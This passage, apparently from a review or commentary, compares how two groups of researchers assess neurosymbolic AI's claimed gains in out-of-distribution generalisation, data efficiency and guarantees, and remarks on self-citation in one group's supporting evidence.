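They are more cautious about out-of-distribution generalisation, which they treat as a hypothesis. The encouraging results they cite come from tasks such as sorting longer lists, adding longer numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks, where the shifts are all favourable because the rules stay the same. They call for tests of how the benefit depends on whether the knowledge still holds in the new setting.

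Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, they write that adding knowledge can make learning substantially more data-efficient than in purely neural baselines. In support, they cite, among others, the papers that introduced DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, each of which shares an author with theirs, so the statement adds little independent evidence. They also apply their framework to systems such as AlphaGo and language models that use tools, but the success of those systems doesn't show how much the explicit knowledge contributed.

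Marra and colleagues also work on these methods and have as much reason to promote them, so their caution about data and generalisation carries more weight. The two papers agree more closely on guarantees, since Chiatti and colleagues also describe extending guarantees to complex real-world systems as an open challenge.
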